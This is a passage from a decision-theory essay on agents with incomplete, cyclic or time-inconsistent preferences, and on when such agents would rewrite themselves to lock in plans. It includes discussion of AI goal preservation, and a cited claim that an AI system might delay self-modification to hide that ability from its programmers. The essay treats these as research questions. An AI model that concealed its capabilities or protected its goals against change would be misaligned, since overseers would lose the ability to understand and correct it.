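Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that if Kay accepts the course, there is only a one-in-two chance that the company will offer her the seven-day holiday. If she accepts and then swaps if she can, she has an even chance of ending up with the course or the seven-day holiday. She follows any preference she has between this lottery and the six-day holiday. If she has none, neither choice is dominated. Petersen likewise pointed out that the results for DSM don't depend on the size of the tree.

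Thornley is right about each choice taken separately, but the Caprice Rule also tells Kay to pick arbitrarily among the plans that remain. Suppose she has no preference between any of these three:

- keep the six-day holiday;
- accept the course and stay on it whatever happens;
- accept the course and swap it for the seven-day holiday if she can.

If she tosses a coin to choose between the first two plans, she has a 50% chance of six days and a 50% chance of the course. The third plan gives her a 50% chance of seven days and a 50% chance of the course. She should therefore prefer committing to the third plan over tossing the coin. This again relies on comparing overall probabilities, because in some states the coin toss and the third plan give her outcomes she can't compare. Thornley appears to accept this way of comparing lotteries, since he says his claims about dominance also hold for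 versions of dominance stated in probabilities.

This comes closer to what Petersen asked for, because Kay herself strictly prefers committing over making the arbitrary pick that the Caprice Rule seems to allow. It also somewhat supports Wentworth's suspicion that uncertainty about future trades makes gaps more harmful. But she commits only to a single plan, and she still has no preference between that plan and keeping the six-day holiday. She could get the same benefit by counting the coin toss as a fourth plan and ruling it out before she picks.

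## What rewriting adds for an agent that already keeps its plans

Hardcoding means rewriting oneself so that a plan, or a ranking of plans, governs later choices without further deliberation. Kay could get the benefit of committing to a plan without hardcoding it. An agent that always keeps its plans makes the same choices in any decision tree it has foreseen, whether or not it hardcodes those plans. Any gain from rewriting itself must therefore come from something other than its choices in those trees.

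### How much a rewrite is worth

Ray gives every lottery a value, so we can calculate how much he would pay to hardcode a plan. In the tree where a 25% event lets him choose between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, he initially values the plan to gamble at $1,024 and the plan to take the money at $871. He would pay up to about $153 at the start to hardcode the plan to gamble if he were certain to abandon it otherwise, and nothing if he were certain to keep to it.

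If Ray might waver, the price is somewhere in between:

| Chance that Ray abandons the gamble | Value of his prospect at the start | Most he would pay to hardcode it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | $0 |
| 10% | 1,020 | $4 |
| 50% | 999 | $25 |
| 90% | 949 | $75 |
| 100% | 871 | $153 |

Even a 10% chance that Ray keeps to his plan halves the price, because he gives small chances a lot of weight. With that 10% chance, he has an overall 2% chance of winning $4,000 instead of $3,000, which adds 88 to the value of his prospect but only $20 to his average winnings.

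Any downside to rewriting itself gives a perfectly resolute agent a reason to refuse. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that modifies itself only if the change strictly increases value, since otherwise it has no reason to make the effort. If this agent judges changes by its current utility function, it never rewrites that function.

An agent can also make sacrifices for self-control without rewriting itself. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma describes the sophisticated TV viewer's decision to watch nothing as a way of binding herself that involves a sacrifice she could have avoided if she had been able to resist temptation.

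Some philosophers doubt that anyone can keep a plan against their own preference. Verbeek (2007) discusses Jon Elster's view that an agent prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x when offered both. If so, Ulysses can expect to get home only by using a commitment device, an act that removes some of his later options. Ray would need one too, unless adopting a plan changed his preferences or removed his options. On the revision and constraint accounts, adopting a plan does one or the other, so it is already a kind of rewrite and hardcoding adds little.

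A rewrite is also an extra option in the decision tree, and it may have large drawbacks. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that if they are large enough, an agent with cyclic preferences will prefer not to change or constrain itself, and then it faces the original money pump.

Suppose Jay can't keep a plan unaided. In the Upfront Money Pump, he can pay the recruiter a fee and keep job A, or pay for a rewrite that makes him turn down every offer. If the rewrite costs more than the fee, he would rather pay the recruiter. But he could also buy a rewrite that makes him hold out for job C, and he might prefer C, less the cost of the rewrite, to A, less the fee. He would then refuse every rewrite only if the price were high enough to reverse that preference too. Resolute Jay, by contrast, keeps A without buying anything.

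AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. It has to detect the incoherence, face a realistic loss large enough to make the problem a priority, treat that loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its preferences. An agent that keeps its plans doesn't meet the second condition, at least for the losses it can avoid by planning.

### Gains that don't depend on wavering

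A resolute agent may still want to save computation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that some rewrites could make an agent faster while leaving its behaviour essentially the same. They cite the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Ray may have to compare many plans to find his best one, so it makes sense for him to store the plan he finds. He can do this without changing his preferences.

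Hardcoding can also protect an agent from interference or accident. After Kay turns down the seven-day holiday, she avoids the six-day one only because she remembers what she could have had. If somebody erased that memory, she might take the six-day holiday, unless she had rewritten herself to prefer the painting course to it.

There is a well-known argument that agents will protect their goals, but it mostly supports leaving them as they are. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces it to Schmidhuber and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. If an agent changes its utility function, its future selves will produce less utility as measured by the current function, so the agent should avoid the change. Everitt and colleagues showed that this holds under three assumptions:

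- The agent predicts future scenarios and evaluates them by its current utility function.
- It can predict how a rewrite would affect its later behaviour.
- The utility function doesn't itself endorse the rewrite.

Some common learning methods break these assumptions. Model-free agents, which learn what to do without modeling their surroundings, break the first, and Q-learning breaks the second. The argument doesn't apply to Jay, Kay or Ray, because none of them has a single utility function to protect. But it would apply to any of them after a rewrite that gave it one, which could make the rewrite hard to reverse.

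The best reason for a resolute agent to rewrite itself is to convince others that it will keep its plans. In Gauthier's example of the two farmers, the second farmer helps with the first harvest only if he believes the first farmer will return the help. A resolute first farmer would return it, but the second farmer can't see his resolve and may refuse to help. If the first farmer could show that he had rewritten himself so that he would have to keep his promise, both would gain.

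Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) make a similar point about blackmail in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. An AI system vulnerable to blackmail might benefit from making itself intrinsically averse to giving in, provided the blackmailer could observe the change. The system might have refused anyway, but the rewrite could prevent the threat. Here the resolute agent gains from how other people respond to the rewrite, so one that nobody can observe wouldn't provide that gain.

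Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an agent might not rewrite itself even when it distrusts its later choices. Its creators may have prevented it. It may dislike the change in itself, or find that it can't remove a conflict between its goals without giving up one of them. It may also have other ways of binding its future self, such as reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information so that it defers to the earlier self's wishes. Weakening its future self can backfire if that self meets a situation the earlier self didn't plan for.

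Two of their reasons explain why a system might postpone a rewrite. It may want to hide from its programmers that it can modify itself, or it may have something more urgent to do. So a system that hasn't rewritten itself may still intend to.

### The plan, the ranking or a utility function

An agent that rewrites itself could write in the plan it has chosen, its existing ranking of plans, or a utility function that fits the plan. All three produce the same choices in a decision tree the agent has foreseen, but they may lead to different choices when something unexpected happens.

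Suppose Ray has hardcoded the gamble in one of these ways. The chance event goes well for him, and he is about to choose when somebody unexpectedly raises the certain amount above $3,000.

| What Ray wrote in | $3,000, as foreseen | Raised to $3,300 | Raised to $3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan to gamble, whatever the alternative | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |
| His ranking of plans from the start | Gambles | Gambles | Takes the money |
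| A utility function equal to his winnings | Gambles | Takes the money | Takes the money |

If he wrote in his ranking from the start, he still counts the 75% chance of nothing. He values gambling at 1,024, a 25% chance of $3,300 at 958, and a 25% chance of $3,600 at 1,045, so he turns down a certain $3,300 but takes a certain $3,600. If he wrote in the utility function, he takes any certain amount above the gamble's average of $3,200.

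Other utility functions also fit his plan, so the plan doesn't determine which one to write in. If he made utility equal to the square of his winnings, he would still gamble rather than take $3,000, but he would turn down the $3,300 as well. He could ask which function would serve him best if the offer changed, but he would have to answer using his existing ranking, and then he could just write in that ranking.

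Kay has the same difficulty with her weights. Her plan to take (3,3) in the spring and (10,0) in the autumn is best at any weight on her children between 1/4 and 3/4. In the winter, she unexpectedly has to choose between (2,0) and (0,2). She would choose her children if the weight were above 1/2 and painting if it were below. If she had written in only her plan, it wouldn't cover this choice. If she had written in her existing ranking, gaps included, she could take either. So choosing a weight is a further decision that her old preferences don't settle.

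Everitt and colleagues use separate models for an agent that can rewrite its policy (its rule for choosing actions) and one that can rewrite its utility function. Every policy fits some utility function, so Kay could also write her plan into her utility function. But this would give her no more guidance than the plan itself when she faces a choice the plan doesn't cover.

### Rewriting an agent with cyclic preferences

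Jay would rank rewrites that lead him to jobs A, B and C in the same circle as the jobs themselves, so a recruiter could exploit him by trading programs instead of contracts. Suppose Jay has a program that would make him hold on to A. The recruiter offers to swap it for a program for C, then swap that for one for B, and finally return the original program for a small fee. Jay prefers each program to the last, so if he is myopic, he would pay the fee and end up with the program he started with. Running a program that changes his preferences ends the cycle, because he then judges by the new ones. Which job he ends up preferring depends on when he stops trading and runs the program he has.

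He could instead write in a complete ordering of the jobs. Three orderings each keep two of his three preferences:

| Ordering, best first | Present preference it gives up |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A |
| B, C, A | A over B |
| C, A, B | B over C |

His preferences don't determine which one he should give up, and they give him a reason to keep all three. Suppose he will face a single menu, containing either all three jobs or just two of them. If he doesn't rewrite himself, he can resolve to take A from the full menu and the job he prefers from any pair. If he rewrites himself to have the first ordering, he makes the same choices except when the menu is just A and C, where he takes A although he currently prefers C. By his present preferences, the rewrite leaves him worse off on that menu and no better off on the others.

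This conclusion depends on comparing the outcomes menu by menu. Suppose instead that he knows only that each pair of jobs is equally likely to come up, and he compares his overall chances of getting each job. He has a one-in-three chance of each whether he always takes the job he prefers or always takes the one he likes less. Judged by these chances, a rewrite that reversed all his preferences would do him no harm.

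Grace, of AI Impacts, argues that incoherent agents have a general problem of this kind. A series of trades can cost Jay money even though each exchange looks good to him. He could conclude from the loss that his preferences need reform, or from the exchanges that losing the money was good. Grace asks why he should reform his preferences because of the loss and ignore the exchanges.

Grace's example is an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, so it is implicitly indifferent to losing a dollar, and by repeating the swaps it can lose any amount. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then it values the loaf at both one apple and two apples, and the incoherence spreads to bread. Grace compares this to logic, where everything follows from a contradiction. Such an agent can justify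 becoming less coherent just as well as it can justify becoming more coherent.

Grace presents this tentatively. She notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to value everything equally and seem to become more coherent over time. She asks what pushes them toward coherence.

Resolute Jay has a partial answer. He can compare job A directly with job A minus a fee, and he prefers to keep the money. He can decide to give this comparison priority over any chain of trades that leads to the opposite conclusion, but then he already avoids the loss and no longer needs the rewrite. Grace's argument also has less force for Kay and Ray. Kay's gaps aren't ties, so she can't chain them together to reach something worse. Ray's ranking of lotteries has no cycles at any one time.

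### Rewriting an agent with gaps

Kay can rewrite herself with any weight that leads to an efficient plan. She has no preference between the resulting plans, and she could carry out each of them without a rewrite. If she loses nothing by rewriting, she may do it, but she doesn't have to. If she would lose even an hour with her children, she should refuse, because she could follow the same plan and keep the hour. The contract argument in *Why Not Subagents* gives her a reason to close her gaps only if she would otherwise choose badly.

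However, an agent may do something it has no reason to do. Suppose rewriting is free and Kay picks arbitrarily among her permissible options, with a 1% chance each day of picking a rewrite. She then has about a 97% chance of closing her gaps within a year. She would be unlikely to reopen them, because once she had a weight of 1/2, she would expect a version of herself with gaps to pick plans that scored lower at that weight.

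This is a problem for Thornley's proposal, since he wants AI systems to keep their gaps. A system with no reason to close its gaps might still close them. A small penalty for rewriting would help, as would a rule like the one in *Model-based Utility Functions*, under which the system changes itself only for a strict gain.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025, revised 2026), Wang doubts that current AI agents could close a gap the way people do. One example is a student, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his mother. Wang doesn't count tossing a coin as resolving the choice. To resolve it, the student has to come to prefer one option through deliberation, and in doing so he remakes himself.

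Wang argues that AI agents can't do this because no known technology lets them change their objectives as people do. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang bases this claim on expert judgement and accepts that it is hard to prove.

Hardcoding requires much less. Wang grants that an agent could easily pick an option at random or apply a fixed set of weights. Wang also suggests building agents from several reward models with slightly different weights, so that an agent has a preference only when all the models agree. Such an agent would resemble Kay. It could complete its preferences by keeping one model and discarding the rest, but Wang would say it had picked arbitrarily unless it had deliberated about which model to keep.

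Wang leaves open whether we should want AI agents that can do more than this. Such agents might adopt goals that conflict with ours, their changing objectives might be harder to interpret, and some trade-offs between values may be for people to make. But some decisions may come up where we can't wait for a human and a random pick would be inappropriate. Wang adds that if it makes sense to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices at all, they would have to resolve those choices themselves.

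A commenter in an online discussion of incomplete preferences gave a different argument for closing gaps. The commenter claimed that for any interesting and capable agent with gaps, someone could build a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, often trivially. The second agent would often be simpler and more natural because it wouldn't need a rule like DSM. The commenter added that if DSM has no disadvantages, a powerful agent that follows it will still tend to get what it wants, which may not be what we want.

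The claim about simplicity is plausible for an agent like Kay. Suppose she faces ten separate trees with three options each, and her utilities add up across them. She then has 59,049 combined plans to compare. With a fixed weight, she can instead score the 30 options and take the best in each tree. She also no longer has to remember the options she turned down.

This might lead a designer to build the simpler agent, or a training process to favour it. It gives Kay less reason to become that agent, because she can use a weight as a shortcut for one plan, then drop it and, if she keeps her gaps, use a different weight next year. A simpler agent with similar power could still act differently, which matters for Thornley's proposal because the gaps there are meant to change what the agent does.

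### When the agent rewrites itself

Ray can rank every rewrite, but his ranking depends on when he makes it. Before the chance event, he would hardcode the gamble as his best plan, but if he waits until he gets to choose, he would write in the $3,000 instead. He would have paid up to $153 at the start to lock in the gamble. If the lock restricted only his actions and left his preferences unchanged, he would pay up to $257 after the event to remove it, because he then values the gamble at $2,743.

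Miller and Yampolskiy work through a similar problem for an agent that cares less about the future than the present. The agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until it arrives. On Tuesday, it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

| When the agent compares them | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |
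| Tuesday | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 |

On Monday it wants to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. Unlike Jay or Kay, this agent has a complete and transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes as the dates get closer.

The agent can fix this by dividing by 1 + t + m instead, where m is the number of days since the rewrite. If it makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday it compares 16/2 with 30/3 and waits for the 30. If it makes the same change on Tuesday, it takes the 16. The same formula leads to different choices because it preserves the preferences the agent had on the day of the rewrite.

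The rewrite also makes the agent more patient as time passes. On the first day, a payment tomorrow counts half as much as the same payment today. After 99 days, a payment the next day counts 100/101 as much as one that day, because the agent still weighs those two days as it did on the first day. The rewrite requires a reliable measure of elapsed time, and the last reason Miller and Yampolskiy give for why the agent might not go ahead is that relativity could make such a measure unavailable. A later self that wanted to change its trade-offs could travel near the speed of light or close to a black hole, so that less time passed for it.

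Ray's rewrite has no such clock, but it must preserve the risks he faced when he made it. If he writes in his ranking before the chance event, afterward he still judges each option as if he had only a 25% chance of receiving it. He therefore sticks to the gamble instead of taking $3,000, but he still isn't an expected-utility maximiser. If the certain amount unexpectedly rises to $3,600, he prefers it to an 80% chance of $4,000. But if he is unexpectedly offered a choice between a 25% chance of $3,600 and a 20% chance of $4,000, he prefers the chance of $4,000, by 520 to 517. These are the same two options with a 75% chance of nothing added to each, so he still violates independence after the rewrite.
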